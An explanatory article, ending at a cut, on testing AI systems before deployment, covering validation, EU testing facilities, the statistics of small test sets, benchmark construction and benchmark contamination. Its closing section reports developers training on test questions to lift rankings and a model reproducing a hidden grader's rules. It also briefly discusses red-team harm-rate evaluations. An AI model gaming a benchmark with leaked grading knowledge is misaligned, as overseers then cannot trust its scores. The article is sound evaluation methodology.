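# Testing AI systems before deployment: performance, security and ethics

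## What pre-deployment validation is and who carries it out

Pre-deployment validation means checking that an AI system meets the requirements of its intended job before it goes into wide use. Testers do this in a structured environment, such as a benchmark server, a simulated power grid, a test farm or a closed-off part of a hospital's computer network. They may work for the developer, the buyer, an independent laboratory or a government.

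Testers check a system's performance, security and ethics. Performance tests show whether the system does its task. Security tests show whether it still does the task and protects its data when somebody attacks it. Ethics here means fairness between groups of people, privacy, transparency about how the system works, and a human's ability to oversee and overrule it. These categories overlap. A medical chatbot that recommends too little care for elderly patients is both inaccurate and unfair, and a test of average accuracy may miss the fault if few of the test cases concern elderly patients.

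### A good model in a bad system

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes an example of a chatbot for hospital doctors. The chatbot summarises a patient's medical history and gives triage advice (how urgently the patient needs care, and of what kind).

The model is the trained component, here a large language model (LLM), which produces text in response to text. The system is the whole product: the model, the developer's standing instructions, the filters that screen inputs and outputs, the retrieval component that fetches documents from the hospital's records, the interface and the users. Any of these can cause a bad result. The model might do very well on medical exam questions and still write a dangerous summary because the retrieval component supplied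 last year's medication list. Or a filter against violent content might block a doctor's question about a stab wound.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, points out that a model with a strong leaderboard score may still fail once a developer connects it to specialised data, adds guardrails and uses it in long conversations. An application can also give correct answers despite a fault. IMDA gives the example of one that answers correctly although it retrieved irrelevant documents. A tester who checked only the answers would miss the retrieval fault, which would appear later, when the model could not answer a question from memory.

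NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definitions of verification and validation from the quality-management standard ISO 9000. Verification confirms that developers built a system to its specification. Validation confirms that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, meaning the task, users and conditions for which the supplier offers it. Suppose the hospital's contract asks for summaries of under 200 words with links to the source notes. A chatbot that meets those terms passes verification, but it fails validation if its summaries leave out allergies because the contract doesn't mention them.

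Validation therefore requires knowledge that verification does not, and the knowledge tends to sit with different people. NIST points out that a model's developer understands the model but rarely sees how resellers and end users employ it, while the end user knows the context and lacks the technical insight. Much of the practical difficulty of validation comes from this gap. (The vocabulary is not fully settled either. When NIST published a further draft on testing in August 2026, it was still asking for comments on what the words mean.)

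Which tests are worth running also depends on the system's intended use. For the doctors' chatbot, IMDA treats data leakage and hostile prompts as lesser concerns because only staff can reach it. That judgement would no longer hold if the hospital put the same software on its public website.

### From intake to report

A tester starts by asking the supplier about the product. agrifoodTEF, an EU-funded testing facility for farming and food, asks about the technology, the use case and the target market, then matches the supplier with experts and a site. TEF-Health, its healthcare counterpart, takes each request through acceptance, negotiation and a signed contract before testing begins. The chatbot's supplier would have to state who will use it, on which patients, and what happens to its advice. Without those answers, the tester could verify the product but would have nothing to validate it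 against.

The tester next chooses which risks to consider. IMDA uses five: inaccurate or invented content, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts written to override the safeguards. The tester looks for these risks in each of the chatbot's jobs. In a summary, the chatbot might omit a condition or make one up. In triage, it might misjudge symptoms, or systematically recommend a lower level of care for some groups of patients. The tester then assesses how severe and how likely each failure is. Human review lowers the likelihood, but only up to a point, because a doctor who has to check several hundred summaries a day will start to approve them without checking them properly.

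The test plan turns those risks into test cases, metrics and pass marks. The cases for a medical documentation tool should look like real clinical notes, not multiple-choice questions. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on rare, high-stakes cases. Some pass marks are absolute. IMDA allows no failures on a benchmark for illegal content or advice on self-harm, and Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, which agencies can adjust. Other pass marks require the system to do at least as well as the staff who do the job now, or as the previous version.

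IMDA wants organisations to set the pass mark before they test, so that nobody changes it to suit the scores. They may still lower it afterwards if they can justify doing so, for instance because they have added another safeguard downstream. This is reasonable in principle, but it is also where a team with a launch date has the most room to talk itself into a pass, so a reader of a test report should ask for both the original and the final pass mark.

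The tester then builds the test environment. Singapore AISI recommends that testers access the system as its users will, with the same tools, memory and filters, and that they isolate the environment so that tests cannot affect live services. These aims conflict, because a stand-in for the hospital's record system is safe to experiment on but may lack the incomplete fields and duplicate patient records of the real one.

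During execution, the tester runs the test cases through the whole system more than once, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question. IMDA advises looking at the average, best and worst runs. If the results are poor, component tests help find the cause. The tester examines one part alone, or switches it off and observes what changes.

The last step is a report, and agrifoodTEF promises an independent one that the supplier can show to customers, partners and investors. A useful report also includes the uncertainty of its measurements and the conditions under which they hold. NIST stresses that findings about AI systems are often only probabilistic, and that they become outdated as the system and its surroundings change.

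### Scoring the answers

To score a system, testers need ground truth, the answers or labels they take as correct. For a triage chatbot, this might be the verdict of a panel of doctors or a record of what later happened to each patient. The two can disagree, so the chatbot may score higher against one than the other.

Suppose the panel reads 1,000 cases and judges 50 of them urgent. The chatbot flags 60 cases as urgent and is right about 40. The other 20 are false positives, or false alarms, and the 10 urgent cases it missed are false negatives. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but a chatbot that never flagged anyone would score 95%. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were urgent, which is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall, which doctors usually call sensitivity, is the share of urgent cases that the chatbot flagged, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%.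 A developer can usually raise one by making the chatbot quicker or slower to flag cases, but this tends to lower the other. Which error is worse depends on the use. In triage, missing an emergency is generally worse than examining someone unnecessarily.

Free text is harder to score, because two good summaries may share few words. One method that IMDA describes is to split a summary into separate factual claims and check each against a reference summary:

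- precision = accurate claims in the output ÷ all claims in the output
- completeness = accurate claims in the output ÷ all claims in the reference

If nine of the ten claims in the chatbot's summary are accurate and the reference contains fifteen claims, precision is 90% but completeness is only 60%. IMDA notes that some developers of question-answering tools may prioritize precision, since users can always ask a follow-up question. That reasoning applies less well to medical summaries, because the doctor has no way of knowing what to ask about.

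Comparing thousands of claims by hand is slow, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Unlike a simple word-matching program, it can recognise the same claim in different words. But it can grade the same answer differently on different runs, may favour longer answers, and may share the weakness that the tester is looking for. If the chatbot and the judge both lack information about a drug interaction, the judge will miss the chatbot's error. IMDA advises having human experts check a sample of the grades, especially where the stakes are high.

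### The European testing facilities

A small company with a medical chatbot or a weeding robot rarely has a hospital or a farm to test it in. The EU therefore co-funds testing and experimentation facilities (TEFs), which are networks of sites where suppliers test nearly finished AI products under realistic conditions. The four main TEFs are agrifoodTEF, TEF-Health, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, and CitCom.ai for cities, which covers energy, mobility and urban services. They launched in Copenhagen on 27 June 2023 with 128 partners and €220 million, of which €110 million was EU money spread over five years, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions*.

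TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reproduces the Commission's answers to applicants, gives the planned EU funding as €30 million for each of the farming, health and manufacturing facilities and €20 million for the cities facility, CitCom.ai. Matching funds from national or other sources would bring the totals to about €60 million for each of the first three and €40 million for CitCom.ai, in line with the European Commission's range of €40 to 60 million per project. Each facility is a single consortium of nodes, which offer the full range of services, and in some cases smaller satellites such as test farms. TEF-Health's *About* page lists nine nodes and 52 partners in ten countries, including hospitals, universities and national testing laboratories.

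The facilities take products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8. The scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a product with a record in actual use. Level 6 means a demonstration in a realistic setting, level 7 a prototype at work under operating conditions, and level 8 a complete and qualified system. The Commission describes these as technologies that have passed their laboratory tests but still need substantial testing in real environments before deployment. The limits vary somewhat in practice. In one Portuguese call, TEF-Health expects products to finish anywhere between levels 5 and 9.

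What can a customer order? TEF-Health's *Virtual services* catalogue covers all three kinds of requirement:

- For performance, the French national testing laboratory LNE evaluates a system on a dataset whose quality it also assesses, which takes about two months. In a separate robustness test it adds artificial noise, blur or missing pixels to the data.
- For security, LNE offers a cybersecurity evaluation of AI systems, and the Belgian research centre CETIC scans software for known weaknesses and attempts break-ins.
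- For fairness, the Karolinska Institute in Sweden breaks a model's results down by age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes, in two to three weeks.

The Belgian hospital network HUmani has its own clinicians and IT staff assess products on site against targets set in advance. AI-MATTERS offered about 290 services when it opened, its coordinator said in FIWARE's press release *xTEF are Open for Business*.

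The facilities exist partly because such testing is too expensive for small firms. The Commission originally expected small and medium-sized firms to pay nothing during the funded period. TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026), the brochure of its Belgian node, lists only a partial discount for most services. CETIC charges €1,144 a day for testing and validating an AI model, or €858 at the reduced rate, so twenty days of work would cost an eligible start-up over €17,000.

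A TEF typically draws up a plan for one customer and gives the report to that customer, who decides whom to show it to. An early FIWARE press release likened the facilities to Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests cars. The comparison is slightly generous, because Euro NCAP puts cars through a common set of crashes and publishes the ratings so that buyers can compare models. The Commission does not want the facilities to replace certification bodies, although LNE lists certification of AI processes among the services that the programme can subsidise.

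Testing facilities for energy came later, under a different EU programme, Horizon Europe. Futurium's *Energy AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities* describes three projects, EnerTEF, AI-EFFECT and EnergyGuard. They rely heavily on digital twins, which are detailed computer simulations of real installations, because no grid operator will let untested software control a live network. In EnergyGuard, developers first try their software in a realistic test area, then move it to an "acceptance environment", where a structured scoring scheme helps assess its trustworthiness.

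### Other testers, and the kinds of evidence

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests. NIST also runs blind tests. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Government AI institutes develop test methods together through an international network, and some of them examine the most capable models before release. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. EU countries must set up at least one for AI by 2 August 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

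A hospital deciding whether to deploy its chatbot could use several kinds of evidence from such bodies: statistical theory about how much a given number of test cases can prove, scores on datasets, simulated attacks, and trials with doctors and patients. For a weeding robot, physical tests in a field would matter more than most of these. Case reports on earlier applications, comparisons between laboratories that tested the same system, and follow-up after deployment give the buyer some idea of how far to trust the other evidence.

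## What a limited number of tests can prove

Suppose the hospital's chatbot summarises 300 patient histories and a panel of doctors finds no serious error in any of them. The hospital may use it a million times, so it needs to know the failure rate on untested histories. A tester can estimate that rate from the 300 results if two conditions hold. The 300 histories must be a random sample of those the chatbot will summarise in use, and they must be independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. Real test sets rarely meet both conditions, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow for one that does.

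### No failures in 300 cases

Call the true failure rate p. The chatbot passes any one case with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, a clean run of 300 would be a fluke of about one in five million. If p were 0.1%, a clean run would happen 74% of the time. So the result practically excludes the first rate and barely counts against the second. By convention, testers draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

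(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper limit for p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, for samples of more than 30, when some were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. For smaller samples, testers can use the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

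With 300 cases the limit is 3/300, or 1%. A 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 bad summaries in a million uses. The test result is compatible with that many, or with none. The "95%" describes the method. If testers drew many fresh samples and calculated a limit from each, at least 95% of the limits would lie above the true rate.

The sample sizes that IMDA suggests look small. A system that passes all 50 prompts in a test could still have a failure rate of almost 6%, and one that passes all 200 could still have a rate of 1.5%.

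One objection is that the limit leaves out everything the tester knew beforehand. If an earlier version failed twice in 100,000 uses, few people would plan for 10,000 failures in a million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian analysis, which combines the test result with a prior, a stated estimate of how likely each failure rate was before the test. It argues that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when it is used in a later calculation, such as how many staff to hire to correct errors. That seems right for planning, but a Bayesian analysis is more awkward in a supplier's test report, because the buyer has to trust the supplier's prior as well as the data.

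The same formula gives the chance that a bad system passes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that complies with 1% of such requests has a 0.5% chance of refusing all 520, while one that complies with 0.1% has a 59% chance. AdvBench therefore detects common failures quite well but often misses rare ones.

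Comparing two systems takes many more test cases than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. Using the AdvBench prompts instead gives a 23% chance.

### 275 million miles

Some failures are so serious that even a very low rate matters. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In the United States in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as an independent trial, Kalra and Paddock used the formula above, rearranged to give the number of miles:

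n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to finish this test, and one death would spoil the result. Kalra and Paddock also considered two harder questions. The first was how far the cars must drive to estimate their failure rate to within 20%. The second was how far they must drive for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting that they are 20% better than human drivers, if they are.

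| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show, without a single failure, a rate no worse than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Safer cars fail less often, so their failure rates take longer to measure. If their death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to show it. The table gives a much lower figure for crashes, 1.6 million miles, which is about a month's driving for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015. Ten years later Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had passed 170 million miles without a human driver, but it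 drove most of them in commercial service, after the decision to deploy that the test miles were supposed to inform.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other evidence, such as simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, and that even then some uncertainty would remain. Software that runs without a car is cheaper to test, but the same arithmetic applies. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. A chatbot could perhaps produce that many summaries, but no panel of doctors could read them all.

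### Related cases and small groups

So far every case has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 300 histories come from only 30 patients, ten from each. If the chatbot misreads one note about a patient's unusual kidney disease, it will probably misread the others, so the tester learns less from that patient's tenth history than from the first.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the standard correction, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. For groups of m cases, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

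design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 cases are then equivalent to about 300 ÷ 3.7 = 81 independent ones, and the upper limit after a run with no failures rises from 1% to roughly 3.7%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the rule of three is only a rough guide, and that a proper limit requires modelling the dependence itself. Taking ten more histories from each of the same patients would double the work but raise the effective number only from 81 to 90, far less than adding histories from new patients would.

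The loss can be much larger than in this example. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of whether LLMs can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, generates its questions from a limited set of diagnostic rules, about 45 per rule. The correlation among questions from the same rule averaged 0.9 across 30 models, so the benchmark of several thousand questions had an effective size of about 130. Correcting for this widened the margin of error for a model scoring 75% from ±1.2 percentage points to ±7.5. Three leading models had scored within a point of one another, and after the correction it was impossible to tell which was best.

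Repeated answers to the same question are also related. Kaur discusses the published results for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the published figure counts prompts, not responses. Readers can work out that the share of prompts that drew a harmful response was probably between 0.3% and 3.1%, but not how often a user would have received one, which is what matters in deployment.

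Looking at one group of patients also reduces the number of relevant cases. Suppose the 300 histories are independent after all, 50 of them concern patients over 80, and the chatbot makes serious errors in two of those 50. The measured error rate is 4%, but plausible true rates range from 0.5% to 14%. The lower limit is the rate at which two or more errors would turn up 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would. A rate of 0.5% might be acceptable, but 14% would probably end the project.

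The usual shortcut, found in many spreadsheets, assumes that sampling errors follow a bell curve. Here it gives a range from −1.4% to 9.4%, but a rate cannot be negative, and the upper end is much too low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer and colleagues, 2025) advises against the shortcut when a test set has fewer than a few hundred cases or the cases are related, and recommends exact or Bayesian intervals instead.

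Suppose the chatbot also made two errors among the 250 younger patients, a rate of 0.8%. Its error rate would then be five times as high for the over-80s. But if it were equally reliable for both groups, chance alone would put at least two of the four errors among the over-80s about 13% of the time. To bring the upper limit on the over-80s' error rate down to 1%, the tester needs 300 error-free cases from that group, and the same again for every other group the hospital cares about. Drug-safety specialists already apply the rule of three separately to age and gender groups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

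### Cases from the wrong population

All these problems shrink as the sample grows, but a larger sample does not correct for drawing cases from the wrong population. Suppose the chatbot fails on every scanned handwritten note and on no others. Such notes make up one in 1,000 of the test cases, which came from a modern university hospital, but one in five of the notes at the rural clinic that buys the product. A test of 300 cases would probably include no scanned notes and find no failures. A test of 300,000 would measure the failure rate very precisely as 0.1%, but the rate at the clinic would be 20%.

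Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on the test population sets no limit on the failure rate in use unless the tester adds an assumption linking the test population to real use. To see how much the two can differ, Kaur measured the similarity in wording and meaning between two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, and about 9,000 questions that real users had asked chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is unsurprising, because the designers of both sets wanted to imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. It would be more useful to know whether the prompts resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

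Even a sample that was representative on the day of the test can go out of date. The hospital might adopt a new form for its notes, a new drug might come into use, or doctors might start pasting in longer histories once they find that the chatbot handles short ones. This difference between the tested cases and later ones is called distribution shift. If testers know what has changed, they can sometimes partly correct for it. For example, if they have separate failure rates for typed and scanned notes, they can recalculate the overall rate for a clinic where one note in five is scanned, but they cannot do this for a kind of note that nobody thought to include in the test.

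### Statistical models of test scores

Testers can often learn more from the test cases they have. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), starts by separating two quantities that evaluators tend to report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a particular test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

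A generalised linear mixed model can estimate generalised accuracy. It estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, then calculates the chance of a correct answer from the two. The method was tried on 22 leading LLMs and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower intervals.

The method also shows where the uncertainty comes from. NIST compares two groups of questions, one on reading tables and one on spotting invalid arguments, on which some of the LLMs averaged about 83%. A model tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but its answer to the same argument question was more likely to change between runs. Repeating the questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty more for the argument group, while writing new ones would reduce it more for the table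 group.

The narrower intervals depend on assumptions, mainly that the test questions are like a random draw from the wider set and that the statistical model describes their difficulties correctly. Testers can partly check the second assumption from the data, but the first depends on where the questions came from. For the rural clinic, the method would therefore give a narrower interval around the wrong number.

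### Forecasting rare failures

Another approach is to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may still have, say, a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one the next time. If every prompt carried that risk, each might look safe on its own, but 100,000 prompts would almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer.

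Jones and colleagues first estimate this probability for each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the LLM assigns to a particular harmful sentence. They then take the ten riskiest prompts. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the risk of the worst prompt tends to rise along a straight line as the number of prompts grows, so they fit a line to the ten points and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

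The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst result among 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. This is accurate enough to help decide whether a risk is nearer to one in 100 or one in a million, but too imprecise for a regulator to enforce a limit of one in 10,000.

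The forecast works only if the straight line continues beyond the data and the ten riskiest prompts in the test are typical of the extreme ones. Jones and colleagues checked the forecast for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but a popular chatbot may receive billions of prompts. They drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source and did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) suggests that such changes matter a good deal, because its estimates of how often 12 LLMs would use extreme amounts of computing resources varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts.

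Importance sampling avoids extrapolating beyond the data. The tester chooses inputs that are likely to cause failures, then gives each a smaller weight to match how rarely it occurs in real use. This requires knowing how common those inputs are. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the method also works by causing many failures. This may not matter for a chatbot that only writes text, but the failures themselves may be dangerous if an AI agent can delete files or send payments.

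### Stating the exact claim

The easiest remedy is to claim only what the test supports. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret any data. The contract specifies the ability being tested, the number of opportunities to fail, the conditions of use the claim covers, how failures are recorded, and who controls the data. For the hospital, "the chatbot made no serious errors" might become "We are 95% confident that version 3 makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of summaries for adult inpatients at this hospital, based on 300 histories drawn at random from March and judged by two doctors."

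*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested its evaluation method in a control run on 20 components and found no false alarms. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-alarm rate, below the 20% it had set in advance as tolerable. It adds that this limit does not cover kinds of components outside the sample.

Even a careful claim rests on assumptions. The histories must be a random sample, the doctors must recognise serious errors, and what they count must measure the quality the buyer cares about (construct validity). With a careful claim, readers can at least see what to check, but many readers currently lack that information. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer had published the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

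## Tests on benchmark datasets

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. Every system is tested on the same cases, so a buyer can compare rival products and a developer can compare this month's version with last month's. Using a sample of test cases to estimate how well a system will perform in practice assumes that the cases resemble real use and that the answers counted as correct are correct. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the people who built the benchmark.

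### Building a test set

*The ACRE Crop-Weed Dataset* (2023) is a public set of photographs for testing software that distinguishes weeds from crops. It came from ACRE, an EU-funded competition for farm robots, and its makers include LNE, the French testing laboratory.

The first step in building a benchmark dataset is to choose the cases. *The ACRE Crop-Weed Dataset for Benchmarking Weed Detection Models* (Bertoglio and Matteucci, 2025) describes 1,000 images from June 2022 that show maize, beans and four kinds of weed: ryegrass, mustard, matricaria and lamb's quarter. The ACRE team took them by steering a robot through the field by remote control at 0.2 metres per second, with a camera pointing straight down. A model that does well on these images can find those four weeds from above at that stage of growth, but it might still fail on thistles, or on the same weeds in April.

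Next, people label the images. For ACRE, they traced the outlines of the plants by hand. Even naming a plant can be difficult. *Manually annotated and curated dataset of diverse weed species* reports that some of the weed seed the team sowed was impure, so other species came up too. The team labelled these "weed" until an expert could identify them.

Because any one labeller makes mistakes, careful projects have two or more people label the same images independently and ask an expert to settle the disagreements. The rate of agreement shows how reliable the labels are, once the tester has allowed for lucky matches. One measure, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, does this by subtracting the agreement that people would reach by picking among k labels at random:

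kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

If two people choose among six species and agree on 90% of plants, their kappa is 0.88. If experts disagree about one plant in ten, the difference between models that score 97% and 98% means very little.

The makers then document the dataset. ACRE comes with a datasheet, a set of answers to standard questions about why the dataset exists, what the images show and how the team collected them. A tester can use the datasheet to check whether the images resemble the customer's fields.

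The test images must be separate from those used to train the model. Separating them by field or by year is safer than splitting them at random, because a slow-moving camera can film the same plant many times, and a random split would put images of that plant in both sets. Bertoglio and Matteucci separated the images by year in one experiment, training models on datasets from earlier years and testing them on ACRE.

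### Scoring a weed detector

A supplier who orders agrifoodTEF's *Testing of weed detection* usually sends its model in a container, a software package with everything the model needs to run on another computer. The testers at Josephinum Research in Austria run the model on images and compare its output with ground truth, which they either record themselves or take from an existing benchmark. According to *Testing of plant detection*, a sister service, the work takes up to a month and is possible all year, preferably in winter. A field validation of a weed detector can take six to eight months. The customer can choose the plants and the type of task, so two suppliers' reports may not be comparable unless both used the same data. Within the agrifoodTEF network, LNE supplies weed pictures, and *Providing benchmark dataset* offers existing images or new ones from the area where the product will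 work.

The tester first has to decide when a detection counts as correct, since a model's box around a weed rarely matches the labeller's box exactly. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the labeller's box is 10 by 10 centimetres, and the model draws a box of the same size 2 centimetres too far to the right. The boxes share 80 square centimetres and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. If the model's box is 4 centimetres off, the IoU falls to 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, a common choice, the first box counts as a correct detection and the second does not.

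Now suppose the images contain 100 weeds. The model reports 90, of which 80 are correct.

- Precision is 80 correct out of 90 detections, or 0.89.
- Recall is 80 found out of 100 weeds, or 0.80.
- F1, which combines them, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.84.

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than a simple average would be, so a model can't get a high F1 by marking every plant as a weed. F1 also depends on the IoU threshold. If ten of the 80 correct boxes have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.7, raising the threshold to 0.7 makes each of them count as both a false alarm and a missed weed, and the same model's F1 drops to 0.74.

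F1 also gives the two kinds of error equal weight, though they may not matter equally to a farmer. A missed weed reduces the yield a little, while a false alarm might destroy a maize plant, or do no harm if the robot hoes bare soil. For some tools, the position of the stem matters more than the outline of the leaves. *The CropAndWeed Dataset* (Steininger, 2023) therefore marks stems as well as boxes and outlines, and covers 74 crop and weed species.

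### Photographs from another team

In *AgrI Challenge*, Brahimi, Laabassi and colleagues (2026) used a competition in Algiers to measure how much it matters who took the pictures in a dataset. Eleven student teams and the organisers each photographed the same six kinds of tree over two days, with whatever devices and methods they liked. They collected 50,673 images on more than 40 models of phone and camera. Brahimi and colleagues then trained two standard image-recognition networks, DenseNet121 and the newer Swin Transformer, on different combinations of the teams' data.

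| Average accuracy | DenseNet121 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one team, tested on that team's other photographs | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| Trained on one team, tested on the other teams' photographs | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Trained on eleven teams, tested on the twelfth | 95.3% | 97.0% |

A supplier who tested DenseNet121 only on its own photographs would have reported an error rate of about 3%, but the error rate on other people's photographs was 19%. The organisers' own dataset was the worst of those from a single team. A DenseNet121 trained on it scored 98.6% on the organisers' photographs and 68.3% on other people's.

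Training on images from eleven teams recovered most of the loss. Brahimi and colleagues credit the variety of the pooled data, but the pool was also roughly ten times larger than a typical team's set. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on one team's 6,556 images transferred worse than a model trained on another team's 2,540. A cleaner experiment would compare models trained on the same number of images, drawn either from one team or from eleven.

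The recovery may also be larger than it would be on a real farm. Every team worked on the grounds of the same agronomy school over the same two days, so some of the "unseen" photographs probably show trees that were in the training data. Brahimi and colleagues removed 7,209 duplicate images, some of which teams had shared with each other or taken from video to enlarge their sets, but their method would not catch two different pictures of the same tree. The drop is therefore more informative than the recovery. If accuracy falls this far between teams on one campus, a buyer in another country should expect at least some loss.

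### Contamination

LLMs learn from a large share of the public internet, where most benchmarks are also found. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways test cases get into training data. Developers may collect a benchmark's files along with other web pages, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may later tune the model on exercises that resemble the test. Some include test questions on purpose to improve their ranking.

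*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured the problem in four base models, which are LLMs that have finished the first stage of training but can't yet hold a conversation. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. A well-trained base model will then produce more questions in the same style. Some of these models wrote out the real test questions and their correct answers, none of which were in the prompt.

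Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One copied problem kept the misspelling "examble" from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. When the experimenters marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved ERNIE from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only 1.5 points.

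The method gives good evidence that contamination occurred, but weaker evidence of how much the contamination helped. ERNIE's score on HumanEval falls from 100 to under 4 after adjustment, but the model could surely solve more than 4% of these problems if it had never seen them, so the adjusted scores are not estimates of ability. The method also misses anything a model learned in paraphrase, because it counts only exact copies.

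In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much contamination raises scores by deliberately training models on test answers. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out which was right, so an uninformed model would score 25%. Singh then trained two versions of each of two LLMs, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, and restructuring them still left a gain of 3 to 6 points. Testers therefore can't remove the effect of contamination just by rephrasing a benchmark. The size of the gain is specific to this set-up, in which Singh chose how often each answer appeared and how strongly the extra training affected the model.

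A model can reproduce a benchmark's grading rules even when its instructions leave them out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task in which an AI agent must harmonise a melody in the style of Bach but isn't given the vocal ranges. When the experimenters asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. When the model worked on tasks normally, an LLM judge found signs of such information in 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

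### Hidden test data

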